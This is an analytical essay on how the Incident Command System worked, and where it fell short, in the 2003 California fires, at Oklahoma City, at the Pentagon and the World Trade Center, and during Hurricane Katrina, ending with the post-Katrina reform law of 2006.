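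Crews that acted alone often used ICS to organize themselves. Leaders formed strike teams from whatever engines were nearby, took command, filled staff positions as needed and began listing who was there. When the larger organization reached them, they could join it as a unit. Interviewees said ICS gave agencies common ground even before there was an effective central command.

Commanders had reasonable objections to this. According to Moynihan's summary of Rohde's study, they worried about losing accountability and about crews attacking whatever was in front of them when a joint strategy might have saved more. They also worried about their credibility, because a crew that has managed without the central command may be reluctant to rejoin it, especially if the crew thinks the command failed.

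In the USDA Forest Service's *Safety Protocol Review* (2004), local incident commanders said circumstances had forced them to bend, adjust or break several safety protocols to protect people and communities. Even when that is the right decision at a particular house, it can be a bad habit to teach.

In Fire Engineering's *FDIC Coverage*, Frazier, whose department fought the Cedar fire, recommends standard procedures that crews can follow until "command catches up with them". The Federal Highway Administration later reprinted the 2003 interviewees' distinction in its guidance, under advice to allow individual initiative. Neither recommendation restores radio contact, but a commander can at least predict what a crew with a standard procedure will do.

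### Too few trained officers in San Diego

According to Moynihan, San Diego was also handicapped by a lack of fire officers with ICS training or experience. State law had tied disaster money to the use of ICS since the 1990s, but evidently that had not produced enough people who could run a large incident.

The confusion continued until enough qualified people filled the command positions. The shortage also made it harder for the city to take part in a command that other agencies had set up. Moynihan notes that higher levels of government tended to leave local departments out, partly because of disputes over jurisdiction and partly because they doubted the departments' ability.

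Many local agencies had already mapped evacuation routes, water sources and the houses that crews could defend, but when these agencies were left out, their maps often did not reach the incident commanders. Crews from elsewhere then drove into smoky neighborhoods without knowing the way out, or assessed houses that someone had already assessed. Interviewees had the best results when a local fire officer with authority to make decisions worked at the command post. Many chiefs felt obliged to stay in their own districts, so that officer usually had to be a deputy or liaison, which again required a department with trained people to spare.

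Training was only part of San Diego's problem. City officials' first reports, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Reports Appraise Response to Fire*, also list too few firefighters, too little equipment and poor communication. The after-action report described in the Associated Press' *Fire Report Outlines San Diego's Weaknesses During Wildfire* (2004) adds shortages of engines and safety gear. Moynihan notes that the fire department's budget was among the lowest in the country per resident, which supports these accounts even though a fire department has an interest in blaming its budget.

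Outside help was scarce too. The San Diego Regional Fire Prevention and Emergency Preparedness Task Force (2004), led by the county sheriff and the city's fire chief, wrote that the area was "initially left alone" to fight the fires. Many crews had gone to fires elsewhere under mutual aid before fires started in their own districts. Trained officers would have used the remaining crews better but could not have replaced the missing ones.

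San Diego struggled to fill its management team positions during the 2003 fire, so it later trained more firefighters in planning, logistics, finance and the team's other work. The city reports that these firefighters managed its part of the 2007 Witch fire without outside help. This is the city's assessment of its own reform, and it doesn't establish that they managed the fire well.

### Setting up command before the fire

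Before the fires of 2003, San Bernardino and Riverside counties each had a Mountain Area Safety Taskforce, a group of government agencies, private companies and volunteer organizations that prepared for fires in mountain communities. For about 18 months, the taskforces used ICS, with a unified command, to organize their planning, and they rehearsed evacuations in tabletop exercises.

Participants told Mission-Centered Solutions and Guidance Group that this cut two or three days off the time needed to set up an effective unified command. Nearly 100,000 people evacuated quickly and without incident. The estimate of time saved isn't based on a comparison with another fire, but it is plausible, because agencies can do much of the work of a new unified command before a fire starts. That work includes finding out who the other agencies are, what they can do and what their representatives have the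 authority to agree to.

The police were probably the clearest example. They had usually run a separate command post at large fires, with their own chain of command. Before the 2003 fires, the taskforce made a training video for them on ICS and basic fire behavior, and the heads of the local police agencies had all their officers trained. During the fires, the police joined the unified command.

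## Oklahoma City in 1995 and the Pentagon in 2001: many agencies at one site

A bomb does most of its damage in seconds and the site does not move, so responders have more time to set up a command than they would at a fast wildfire. But they may disagree more about who should run it. Firefighters want to move wreckage to reach survivors, while investigators want to keep it as evidence. If the building is federal, several agencies can argue that the law puts them in charge.

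Both problems came up in Oklahoma City in 1995 and at the Pentagon in 2001. In each case a local fire officer ran the rescue with the consent of federal agencies that he had no power to command.

### Oklahoma City: an agreement among four officials

At 9:02 a.m. on April 19, 1995, a truck bomb destroyed about a third of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building, where some 600 people worked and about 250 were visiting. The bombing killed 168 people, and local hospitals treated 426. Oklahoma City's firefighters arrived first and set up a command. According to Moynihan, the fire chief, the police chief, the mayor and the senior FBI agent met soon afterward and divided the work. Fire Chief Gary Marrs became incident commander, responsible for finding survivors and recovering bodies. The police chief took security and the perimeter, the FBI agent took the crime scene, and the mayor handled public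 information.

The Stafford Act of 1988, the main federal disaster law, would have allowed the federal government to take control because the emergency was on federal property. FEMA initially wanted to take over, and the local responders did not want to give way. ICS does not specify who should be in charge in such a case. Attorney General Janet Reno settled the dispute by ordering FEMA into a supporting role.

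The FBI deferred without being ordered to. Its senior agent, Bob Ricks, had seen relations between the FBI and local police break down during the 1993 siege of a religious group's compound at Waco, Texas, and was determined to avoid a repeat. Ricks also accepted that the investigation came second to the search for survivors, as did Weldon Kennedy, who soon replaced him. In return, Marrs assured the FBI that his firefighters would take care to preserve evidence.

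This effectively created two commands at one site, which ICS is supposed to prevent. They could coexist because both sides had agreed that rescue took precedence and that the investigation still mattered. If a slab covered both a possible survivor and a piece of the truck, the rescuers could lift it without waiting for permission, but they would try not to destroy the piece of truck. Without an agreed ranking, the two commands would have had to argue about each such slab.

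Oklahoma's emergency management department overstated the case when it later called the response "ultimate proof that the Incident Command System works". Three of the four officials at the first meeting already knew each other as regular golfing partners. Local responders had also taken part in a disaster exercise in Emmitsburg, Maryland, the year before. One local responder recalled that most people did their jobs without orders because they had no way to reach their supervisors. This is good evidence for training people in their roles, but not much evidence about the chain of command. The exercise also can't explain why the FBI cooperated, since federal agencies had not taken part in it.

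### The Pentagon: one commander, then a unified command

American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:38 a.m. on September 11, 2001, killing 184 people and the five hijackers. The most detailed account of the response is the after-action report that Arlington County commissioned from the contractor Titan Systems, whose staff interviewed about 475 participants. The county had an interest in a favorable account, but the report contains 235 recommendations and lessons, many of them about the county's own failings.

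At least four organizations had some claim to authority.

| Organization | Basis of its claim | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Arlington County Fire Department | The fire was in its jurisdiction | Commanded the fire and rescue work until September 21 |
| FBI | A presidential directive made terrorist attacks its responsibility | Collected evidence and recovered bodies, then commanded the site until September 28 |
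| Department of Defense | It controlled the building | Supplied troops and equipment, and took back control on September 28 |
| FEMA | The Stafford Act allowed federal control | Sent search and rescue teams and joined the unified command |

James Schwartz, the fire department's assistant chief for operations, became incident commander. In an account for EMS1, a news site for emergency medical workers, he recalls that he had ordered all idle units back to their firehouses before the plane hit. He reached the Pentagon within ten minutes. Chief Edward Plaugher arrived shortly afterward and decided not to take over because Schwartz had more recent experience running incidents. Plaugher dealt with the press and other outside demands instead.

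Schwartz knew the response would eventually need a unified command. He judged that events were moving too fast for one in the first hours, so he kept sole command and built up his organization. At 6 p.m., in the Secretary of Defense's press briefing room, he met representatives of all the organizations involved. He told them to expect at least eight more days of fire and rescue work. He then explained what ICS was, why he had authority as incident commander, and how they would move to a unified command.

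The new command included senior representatives of the county fire and police departments, the FBI, the Department of Defense and FEMA, along with the leader of the team supporting the search and rescue crews. It met four times a day. Arlington's fire department still made the final decisions, so this was not quite the joint command that the doctrine describes. As in Oklahoma City, everyone had a say but one task took precedence.

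In *First-Responder Commanders Reflect 10 Years Later*, Carlee, Arlington's county manager at the time of the attack, concludes that who is in charge depends on the mission. Tying command to the mission made it easier for the FBI to defer during the fire and rescue work, because it could expect to take command afterward.

Schwartz believed that arriving early was decisive because FEMA, and perhaps other federal agencies, would have taken over if there had been no quick local command. In Falls Church News-Press' *Our Man in Arlington* (2014), he calls the response "a rare incidence of unified command working", which suggests that he did not expect the same result everywhere.

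### Officers from other departments and a seat for FEMA

Incident commanders usually fill the main positions with officers they know from their own department, but Schwartz also brought in people from other jurisdictions. When a task force from Loudoun County arrived at about 1 p.m., he asked its leader, Jack Brown, to run the planning section, then made him liaison to FEMA's search and rescue teams. A battalion chief from the District of Columbia joined the operations staff.

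This was useful for logistics, for example. Arlington's fire department had only 266 career firefighters and no logistics officer. Neighboring Fairfax County's logistics staff had supported the county's search and rescue team after the Oklahoma City bombing and on missions abroad. They taught Arlington's officers how to organize supplies for a long operation and keep the records FEMA required for reimbursement.

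Many of the borrowed officers already knew the people they were working with. Brown was a longtime colleague of Schwartz and had worked in Fairfax County, where Plaugher had served for 24 years. Alexandria's fire chief had spent 15 years in Arlington.

Including FEMA was a bigger break with custom. Local commanders tended to keep the agency at a distance because they felt its officials sometimes arrived and pushed them aside. Schwartz wanted FEMA's expertise and wanted to know where the agency was at all times, and he reasoned that both would be easier with its representative at the command post. The risk was small because Arlington still made the final decisions.

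### What happened when the FBI left the command post

Having agencies in one place helped Schwartz get a warning about a second attack. At about 10:15 on the first morning, FBI agent Chris Combs told him that another hijacked airliner was heading for Washington. The warning came from the FBI's Washington field office, which was in direct contact with aviation authorities, and Combs confirmed it with the control tower at the nearby airport. Schwartz ordered everyone away from the building. The plane was United Airlines Flight 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania.

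Around noon a more senior agent took over for the FBI. The area around Schwartz's command post was crowded, so the new agent set up a separate post nearby and kept Combs with him as an adviser. That left Schwartz without a senior FBI representative. At about 2 p.m., and again the next morning, the airport tower reported an unidentified aircraft approaching, and Schwartz evacuated the site both times. One aircraft was carrying the attorney general and the other the director of FEMA.

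A full evacuation interrupted the firefighting and forced firefighters in heavy gear to move the length of about five football fields. The evacuation on the first afternoon came while crews were still searching for survivors. Arlington County's report treats both false alarms as avoidable, because several agencies at the site should have been able to identify the planes. An FBI agent beside Schwartz might still have failed to identify them, but would have had a much better source than the airport tower.

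The FBI then opened an operations center for federal agencies at Fort Myer, a nearby Army post, and Schwartz agreed to move his command post there. He soon decided that coordinating federal policy and running a fire response were different jobs, and moved back to the Pentagon on September 13. He left one of his assistant chiefs at Fort Myer and asked the FBI to send Combs back to him. With a trusted person in each place, the two centers could work separately and stay in touch.

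### The department that stayed outside

Within five minutes of the crash, Arlington's dispatch center had called the fire departments of Fairfax County, Alexandria and the District of Columbia. It asked each for the same 12 units, including four engines and a command officer, and told them to wait at a staging area until called forward. Fairfax and Alexandria did so. The District's crews drove straight to the Pentagon with about three times as many units as Arlington had requested and started work. Other units came unrequested. Schwartz therefore had to bring freelancing crews under control while he set up his command.

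The District's crews often performed very well beside those from other departments and took direction from supervisors at the scene, but at the command level their department remained independent throughout. This created risks that friendlier relations could not have removed. At one point, a District crew and an Arlington crew were working on different parts of the Pentagon's roof, and neither could have radioed the other for help.

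Moynihan treats the different responses as something close to a natural experiment. The Virginia and District departments all knew ICS, but only the Virginia departments had strong working relationships with Arlington. The comparison is suggestive, but relationships were not the only difference. The northern Virginia departments had agreed to send the nearest units to a fire automatically, even across county lines. The District had to wait for a request, so its crews probably had less practice in joining a neighbor's command. It had also changed its radio system a few months earlier and had not finished connecting it to its neighbors' systems.

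Freelancing also penalized departments that followed instructions. So many outside units had gone directly to the fire that some of Arlington's own crews waited two hours or more to join it. One night a bus brought 24 firefighters from Alexandria, whose stations were minutes away. They reported as they should have and waited until morning, while crews from Loudoun County received one assignment after another. If departments that wait their turn get less to do, some will be tempted not to wait next time.

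### Volunteers and donated goods

Both responses had trouble with help that nobody had requested. Within half an hour, the Red Cross in Oklahoma City had more volunteers than it could handle. Medical volunteers tried to set up their own treatment area, and others left because it took so long to process them. The FBI was worried about the security of the crime scene and issued over 28,000 identification badges to people with access to the site, or about 33 for every person who had been in the building when the bomb went off.

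Trucks full of food, clothing and rescue supplies began to arrive that afternoon, and the responders had no standard procedure for storing or tracking them. Six years later the Pentagon response had much the same problem. Some suppliers sent Arlington goods it had not ordered, or more than it had ordered. Arlington's own units had also made more than 100 purchase requests before the logistics section was fully working. Six months after the attack, the fire department was still negotiating the return of unused goods. Private ambulance crews also drove to the Pentagon on their own initiative, which left fewer ambulances for the rest of the region.

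ICS is badly suited to unrequested help because it assumes that someone has ordered each resource and knows what it can do. A volunteer who turns up with a van of blankets has no supervisor, assignment or place in the plan. Someone has to find out who the volunteer is and whether the blankets are useful, and nobody has time to do that in the first hours.

Help was much easier to use when it came through one person. A manager at the telephone company Southwestern Bell knew Marrs and called to ask what he needed. The company provided 1,500 cell phones and a location for his command post. Construction contractors in Oklahoma City organized themselves and sent a single representative. At the Pentagon, rechargeable flashlights were running down on the first night, so an Arlington officer called a local Home Depot ten minutes before it closed. Within two hours, a truck brought every flashlight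 and battery the store had in stock. Home Depot then stationed a senior manager at the site to handle further requests.

### Separate commands at the World Trade Center

In New York that morning, the fire and police departments ran separate commands. The mayor had issued a directive two months earlier on which agency should lead in each kind of emergency, but the 9/11 Commission found that both departments still considered themselves operationally independent and were not prepared to coordinate fully at a major incident.

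The separation kept information from people who needed it. After the south tower collapsed, police officers in helicopters could see that the north tower was in danger and warned of it over police radio. The fire chiefs below had no link to the helicopters. The Commission concluded that such a link would have helped them greatly, but it declined to estimate how much harm poor coordination did because too many variables were involved. It also found that the lack of coordination had not harmed the evacuation of civilians.

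Oklahoma City also had two commands, so the number of commands alone cannot explain the difference. There, Marrs and the FBI had agreed whose work came first, and they kept talking. The false evacuations at the Pentagon came from a smaller version of New York's problem, in which one agency could have found out what another urgently needed to know, but its people were somewhere else.

The sites were also very different. The Commission noted that the Pentagon attack was a single incident at an accessible site that responders could secure fairly easily, with no damage to other buildings. In New York the fires were about 1,000 feet up in two towers. The Pentagon's better outcome therefore doesn't show what ICS would have achieved in New York. American City & County's *NCR’s Rapid Response* goes too far in holding that the scale of the New York disaster makes any comparison of the responders'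 experiences impossible, since the police and fire departments could have shared a command post at a disaster of any size.

### How much of the success came from ICS?

Better command could have prevented few of the deaths at either site, because most of the victims died immediately. The Pentagon toll was also limited by luck, since the plane hit a newly renovated section that held about 850 workers that morning and would have held about 5,000 when full. It is fairer to judge the Pentagon response by the facts that no responder died and that the building kept operating while part of it burned.

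Conditions at both sites made the response manageable. In Oklahoma City, damage outside a 20-block perimeter was limited. The Pentagon incident was in many ways a very large building fire, which Arlington's officers knew how to fight. Local agencies in both places were still intact after the attacks and could get help within hours.

Personal relationships probably did the most to settle who was in charge. The officials in Oklahoma City knew one another, and Combs, a former New York firefighter, had spent three years as the FBI's liaison to fire departments around Washington. ICS alone did not secure that kind of cooperation, since the District's fire department knew the system and still kept its own command.

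But personal ties could not have organized everyone. By mid-afternoon on September 11, about 3,000 people were working at the Pentagon, and no commander could have known more than a small fraction of them. The Incident Command System helped by giving Schwartz positions he could assign to officers from other counties and a structure he could explain to the military in one meeting. His own department had used it in ordinary emergencies for years.

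The 9/11 Commission considered the Pentagon response a success and recommended that emergency agencies across the country adopt ICS, which the federal government was already making a national requirement. The two responses support that advice, though adopting ICS is not enough by itself. ICS helped turn an agreement about command into a working organization, but the agencies still had to reach that agreement. They also needed a local fire department that still had its people, vehicles and stations after the attack.

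## Hurricane Katrina, the first major test of the national mandate

The national requirement to adopt ICS began when President George W. Bush (2003), in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*, ordered the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write two documents. NIMS would set common rules for emergency response at all levels of government, including ICS. The National Response Plan would apply those rules to federal help in a disaster.

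Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, two and a half years after the order, and was the first major disaster under the new rules. The response failed by almost any measure. Moynihan's *The Response to Hurricane Katrina* puts the deaths at more than 1,800 and the affected area at 92,000 square miles.

### A federal order with a grant condition

The directive bound federal departments, but the president could not give orders to state and local agencies, so Bush used federal grants to encourage them to adopt NIMS. From fiscal year 2005, which began in October 2004, federal departments had to make adoption a condition of preparedness assistance, as far as the law allowed. This assistance pays for work done before a disaster, such as planning and exercises. The condition did not cover disaster relief, whereas California's 1992 law had put at risk part of the state's aid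 for the response itself.

A state could also agree to NIMS long before its staff could run a command post with it. Police Chief Magazine's *NIMS and the Incident Command System* dates NIMS to March 1, 2004, nine months after the directive's deadline for standards to put it into practice. The National Response Plan followed in December. When Katrina struck, agencies had had NIMS for less than 18 months and the plan for about eight. California had given its local agencies 27 months to meet its own rules, and its fire departments had already used ICS for more than a decade. In its grant guidance for fiscal year 2006, the federal Office of Grants and Training still called full adoption a "multi-year phase-in process".

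The directive called for a "single, comprehensive" approach but left much of the existing authority in place. State and local governments generally kept the initial responsibility for an emergency, and federal agencies kept their legal powers. Troops who helped civilians stayed under the Secretary of Defense. A disaster response that included the military would have at least two chains of command unless the leaders of each agreed to work together.

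The response plan also did not fit well with ICS. It grouped federal help into 15 "emergency support functions", such as public works or mass care, each assigned to particular agencies. Howitt and Leonard point out in *Beyond Katrina* that nobody had fully integrated these functions with the NIMS model. An agency responsible for mass care, for example, has work in all four ICS sections.

### Two exercises before the storm

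Before Katrina, DHS tested the new rules in one large exercise, TOPOFF 3. It ran from April 4 to 8, 2005, and simulated biological and chemical terrorist attacks. According to Government Executive's *Exercise months before Katrina showed gaps in response* (2005), the department's inspector general found that people at all levels of government did not understand NIMS or the response plan. Participants were also confused about two federal posts, the Principal Federal Official and the Federal Coordinating Officer. Less than five months later, officials in those posts ran separate commands in Louisiana.

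The inspector general's review came out after the hurricane, so nobody in Louisiana could have used it. But DHS had sponsored the exercise and could have seen the problem in April. It probably had enough time to clarify the two job descriptions in the five months before the hurricane, though far too little to train the whole country.

In the summer of 2004, the other exercise, Hurricane Pam, simulated a major hurricane hitting New Orleans. FEMA had taken five years to find the money for it. The exercise produced a plan that FEMA handed out in the hours before Katrina's landfall, and responders thought the plan was specific enough to use. But FEMA had not paid for the exercise to cover evacuation fully. It also put off a follow-up workshop until shortly before the storm because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Moynihan argues that an earlier and fuller exercise would have helped the agencies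 learn to work together.

### Flooded command posts

New Orleans opened the Superdome, its football stadium, as a shelter of last resort on Sunday, August 28. Katrina came ashore at about 6:10 the next morning, and the city's levees began to fail within hours. *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee, gives the most detailed account of what happened to command. The committee's staff interviewed federal, state and local officials.

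Unlike Oklahoma City and Arlington, New Orleans lost much of what it needed to run a response. The city abandoned its emergency operations center when water flooded City Hall and the backup generator. Police headquarters and the district stations flooded too. The Louisiana National Guard had to leave its headquarters during the response and set up again in a raised parking structure at the Superdome.

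Along the Mississippi coast, Hancock County and Pearl River County also lost their operations centers. The town of Waveland had placed equipment at several points around town and kept a reserve about ten miles north, but lost all of it. One center that kept working was in Jefferson Parish, a Louisiana county next to New Orleans. It was in an old incinerator with cement walls, and the command center, living quarters and generator were on the upper floors. Its phones failed and its fuel ran short, but staff could still work there.

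Louisiana's state operations center in Baton Rouge survived but lost touch with the parishes. It had coordinated with them through conference calls, which more than a dozen parishes joined, along with state and federal agencies, other states and the Red Cross. After the call during landfall on Monday, August 29, there wasn't another until Friday, September 9, 11 days later and almost a week after the evacuation of the Superdome. At two 12-hour operational periods a day, the state would have written 22 action plans in that time without regular reports from the parishes.

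FEMA had a mobile command post called Red October that might have helped. It was a tractor trailer with about 30 workstations, and it was in Shreveport, in northern Louisiana, out of the storm's path. When officials decided to send it to New Orleans, it was too big to get into the flooded city.

### Three federal commands

Jeff Smith, who coordinated Louisiana's response, described "literally three separate Federal commands" in his statement to the House committee. Smith had reason to shift blame to the federal government, but two senior FEMA officials in Louisiana, William Lokey and his deputy Scott Wells, largely agreed with him.

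| Command | Who led it | Intended role | What its leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Field Office | Lokey, as Federal Coordinating Officer | Run the federal response in a unified command with the state | Worked beside Smith, at first in the state operations center |
| Principal Federal Official | Michael Brown, the director of FEMA, then Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard | Represent the Secretary of Homeland Security in the field, without running operations | Allen set up his own command in New Orleans and directed operations |
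| Joint Task Force Katrina | Lieutenant General Russel Honoré | Command the active-duty troops | Accepted requests straight from the parishes |

Under the Stafford Act, the president appoints a Federal Coordinating Officer for each declared disaster, and only that officer can commit federal disaster money. The response plan of 2004 added a second post, the Principal Federal Official, to keep the secretary informed from the scene. When Allen began to run operations from New Orleans, he had no authority to pay for them. Lokey had that authority but was elsewhere. DHS eventually solved the problem by giving Allen both posts.

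Brown had caused a different problem. According to the opening of a U.S. Senate hearing, Secretary Michael Chertoff made him Principal Federal Official on August 30, the day after landfall, even though Brown was hostile to the idea of the post. Lokey and Wells said Brown kept to the rules and did not take over field operations. In Moynihan's account, he largely rejected the role and tried to bypass Chertoff by dealing directly with the White House. Both accounts can be true, because Brown could have left field operations to Lokey and still failed in the post's purpose of keeping Chertoff informed.

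Honoré worked from a Navy ship docked at New Orleans. A request for troops was supposed to go from the parish to the state, then to Lokey, and then to a military liaison officer. Honoré instead took requests directly from parishes and acted on them. The committee acknowledged that the official route had broken down, and Lokey praised the general for "doing what had to be done to get things moving". This was better than waiting for a parish that needed trucks, but each direct deal left Lokey with a less accurate idea of who had been helped and what was still available.

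A White House order putting the soldiers under Lokey would have overridden the arrangement in Bush's own directive. The Defense Department held that it answered to no civilian below the secretary except by choice. The National Guard made the problem harder because its troops reported to the governor of Louisiana, Kathleen Blanco. Federal officials tried to put the Guard and the active-duty troops under one commander, but Blanco refused.

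FEMA had trouble tracking even its own staff. Lokey did not know that one FEMA official, Marty Bahamonde, was in New Orleans during the storm until headquarters told him late on Monday. On the September 9 conference call, parish officials complained that other FEMA staff kept turning up and making promises to local politicians without telling Lokey, the state or the parish operations centers, and one called the result "downright chaos".

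### The Superdome evacuation

Police and National Guard officers at the Superdome could talk face to face, but they still disagreed about who was in charge. Two Guard officers who ran security there told the House committee that the police led and the Guard supported them. Deputy Chief Lonnie Swain, the senior police officer at the stadium, said the opposite. City officials agreed with Swain, reasoning that the state owned the Superdome, so a state force would naturally be in command.

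Each agency thought the other was in command, so no one did the commander's work. This may be worse than the usual dispute, in which agencies fight over command because they want it. When Wells arrived on Wednesday, August 31, he found no one collecting requests, ranking them or sending them on, and apparently no one planning the next steps.

On Tuesday another FEMA official, Phil Parr, had started to plan an evacuation with the Guard. He and a Guard officer worked through most of the night, and by Wednesday morning they had a plan to fly people out in Chinook and Black Hawk helicopters, which they thought would take 30 hours. But Blanco had told the head of the Louisiana Guard, Major General Bennett Landreneau, to ask Honoré for active-duty help. Landreneau then told his officers at the Superdome to stop planning, because Honoré would take over the evacuation. FEMA did not know about the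 request.

Parr testified that the change delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. His estimate relies on his own untested plan, and the helicopters might have had trouble keeping to a 30-hour schedule. But a night of planning was certainly wasted. Parr's partners and the general who stopped them were all in the Guard, so even a conversation within the Guard could have prevented much of that waste.

Conditions were no better at other places where people gathered. By Thursday, between 6,000 and 7,000 people were at a highway interchange known as the Cloverleaf, with 60 state police officers and some Guard troops. Two state police officials who had been at the interchange could not say who was in command or which agency had set up the medical center there. The mayor had opened the city's convention center as another shelter on Tuesday, but no agency tried to set up a command there until Friday.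 Brown and Chertoff first learned from reporters that thousands of people were inside.

### ICS lessons after landfall

Louisiana had accepted NIMS, but much of the staff in its operations center did not know how to use ICS. Wells told the Senate, "If people don't understand ICS, we can't do ICS." The state hired James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA, as a consultant, and one of his employees taught the staff on August 30 and 31, when New Orleans was already under water. Wells thought it was ridiculous to teach unified command at that point and said the lessons added to the confusion.

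By then the state had no good options. It had 40 trained full-time staff, or 20 for each 12-hour shift, and filled the gaps with National Guard troops who were willing but had not trained as emergency managers. About 200 people crowded into a main room meant for 50. Federal agencies and responders from other states turned up unannounced, as did politicians and celebrities with camera crews.

Louisiana's officials rejected the charge that nobody was in control. Brown said that when he arrived at the operations center, he could not work out who was in charge. Smith called such comments "just plain bull". He said he was clearly in charge of the center and that Brown could have found him standing next to Lokey, Brown's own officer. He gave the committee a photograph of himself with Lokey. Two other state officials, William Doran and Jim Ballou, said an outsider could easily mistake the crowding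 for chaos. They thought FEMA should have shown more sympathy and sent more help once it was clear that the storm had overwhelmed the state.

Lokey confirmed that he and Smith had worked closely together, and Parr said some chaos was normal in any disaster. The committee also listened to recordings of the conference calls before landfall and found that Smith ran them in an orderly way. The recordings give some support to Smith's claim that he was in charge of the center, but the calls stopped just when command became difficult. Even if he was in charge of the center, the center may not have been in charge of the response.

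Before landfall, FEMA wanted the state's help with quick plans for six tasks, including search and rescue, medical evacuation and shelter. Wells said state officials were "preoccupied with the evacuation" and worked on only one of the six, the distribution of supplies. Their choice was defensible, because more than a million people left the area in about 40 hours, possibly the largest evacuation of an American city in so short a time. But Louisiana needed the plans it put off to help the people who stayed behind, and a center with more trained staff might have been able to do both.

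### Two air-rescue commands

The Coast Guard saved a great many people, largely outside the unified command. Wells testified that it sent junior officers with no authority over air operations to work with FEMA and the state. The senior officers who had that authority were elsewhere and, he said, refused to meet for joint planning.

The Louisiana National Guard directed its helicopters from the Superdome, and the Coast Guard directed its own from a naval air station at Belle Chasse. Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's air operations, considered the coordination between them sufficient and thought that two commands divided the work effectively. The House committee replied that search and rescue lacked unity of command, regardless of how many lives were saved.

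In its reply, the committee judged the rescues by doctrine rather than results. Jones's argument is stronger for the first hours, when people were on roofs and waiting for a joint plan would have left them there longer. Firefighters defended similar independent action after the California fires of 2003.

The harm came later and mostly on the ground. According to Moynihan, rescuers searched some neighborhoods twice and neglected others. The Coast Guard also kept no record of whom it had rescued or where it had left them, and many of those people ended up stranded without food, water or shelter. Jones's defense covers how two sets of helicopters divided the flying, but not how the pilots coordinated with whoever had to bring water to the landing sites. Oklahoma City's fire department and the FBI had also run two commands, but they had agreed on how their work fitted together. Nobody in New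 Orleans had made a similar arrangement for survivors.

### Was the system unsuited, unused or overwhelmed?

The response to Katrina may have failed because ICS is the wrong tool for a catastrophe, because responders hardly used it, or because the storm destroyed so much that no system would have worked. Each explanation leads to a different policy. If ICS is unsuited to catastrophes, more training in it is a waste. If the main trouble was flooded buildings and dead phones, the money should go to generators and satellite radios.

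Howitt and Leonard make the best case that ICS has limits of its own. They distinguish routine emergencies, which can be severe but are of a kind that agencies have practiced for, from crises, which involve something new. In a crisis, the prepared plan may be useless or even harmful, and people have to notice this and improvise. They also argue that ICS works best when everyone agrees on the aims, as at a building fire. During the California fires of 2003, elected officials attacked the firefighters' strategy and disagreed with one another. There was no proper forum for settling these disputes, and the response nearly faltered. NIMS has no good way to connect political leaders with operational commanders, especially when several governments are involved.

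That criticism fits part of what happened in Louisiana. Even a perfectly trained operations center could not have decided whether the governor or the president should command the National Guard. Coordination also gets harder as a network grows, and one researcher counted more than 500 organizations in the response.

It is much less clear that ordinary ICS procedures failed, because responders in Louisiana seldom got them working. People were confused because they had not learned or practiced the rules, though storm damage made the confusion harder to correct. Participants in the TOPOFF 3 exercise in April 2005 misunderstood the same two federal posts that caused trouble in September, even though no storm had flooded their offices or cut their phones. The officers at the Superdome also did not need a phone to communicate.

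Storm damage explains the 11 days without conference calls. Moynihan reports that the storm knocked out more than 3 million phone lines and about 2,000 cell sites. The damage also explains why the city police, who had lost their stations and many of their vehicles, could not keep order. Moynihan concludes that no responders, however diligent, could have prevented a disaster of this size, though better management could have saved lives and reduced suffering.

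Some of the missing capacity predated the storm. FEMA, which became part of DHS after the terrorist attacks of 2001, had lost funding, influence and experienced staff. Between 15 and 20 percent of its positions were vacant. Its national response teams had shrunk from 125–175 people to about 25 and had received no money for training since 2004. DHS had turned down a request for $80 million to improve them. William Carwile, FEMA's coordinating officer in Mississippi, said the teams sent to the Gulf Coast had never trained together.

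DHS also misread its own plan. Normally the federal government waits for a state to ask for help, but under the new plan it could send help without a request if a catastrophe had overwhelmed the state. DHS sent little help this way until Tuesday, August 30. The House committee thought DHS could reasonably have started on Saturday, given the warnings from the National Weather Service. DHS never used the plan's annex for catastrophes because officials believed it applied only to events without warning, such as terrorist attacks, although a supplement to the annex mentioned hurricanes. Chertoff also declared Katrina an "incident of national significance" on Tuesday, although the president's emergency declaration on Saturday had already made it one.

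Lack of practice best explains the disputes over command, and the storm's destruction best explains the lack of information from the parishes. Neither explains the quarrel between the governor and the White House over troops, and Howitt and Leonard are right that ICS could do little to help with that.

### Why Mississippi is weak evidence

Mississippi seems to offer a test of how much training mattered. Carwile told the Senate that the state's emergency management agency had trained people in ICS before the storm, down to the county emergency managers. "So, it worked well," he said. *A Failure of Initiative* repeats his view and treats ICS as less of a problem there than in Louisiana.

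The comparison has some force because Mississippi was badly hit too. The storm destroyed much of the emergency infrastructure in its coastal counties, and satellite phones and radios were often the only way to communicate. If ICS did work there, damage to infrastructure alone cannot explain why it failed in Louisiana.

But the two states differed in many other ways. Mississippi had no flooded city on the scale of New Orleans, with thousands of people trapped in a stadium and a convention center. Officials have fewer reasons to argue about who is in charge when they mainly have to clear roads and deliver supplies than when they also have to evacuate a city and restore order. The states also had different governors, emergency agencies and FEMA officers, any of which could have made cooperation easier or harder.

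The evidence for Mississippi's success is also thin. It comes from one official describing a response he had helped lead, and he gave no measure of how well it worked. He also reported that communications fell far short of what the coastal counties needed. A fairer test would compare counties with similar damage but different amounts of training.

Alabama shows the limits of such comparisons. It had the fewest command problems of the three states, and its emergency agency had good software for tracking requests. When police in Mobile asked for search and rescue vehicles on the evening of August 29, the state closed the request in 71 minutes. But Alabama was also the least affected, so its good record is weak evidence of how its system would have done in Louisiana. Alabama also depended on FEMA, as the other states did, and Mobile County waited until September 21 for four FEMA staff it had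 requested on August 29.

### The reform law of 2006 and the new federal plan

Congress and the administration responded to the failure by relying more heavily on ICS. According to Moynihan, none of the official reviews questioned the basic wisdom of the system. The White House review recommended that every federal department align its response with NIMS and report through one unified command. It also called for officials at all levels to understand ICS, partly so that they would interfere less with commanders in the field.

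The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* lists six laws, all passed by the same Congress, that changed federal emergency management. The main one was the *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act (PKEMRA) of 2006*, dated October 4 of that year. The act defines a catastrophic incident by the harm it does, whether the cause is natural, terrorist or otherwise human. Under that definition, DHS could not easily have used the absence of terrorism as a reason to treat a huge hurricane as less than a catastrophe.

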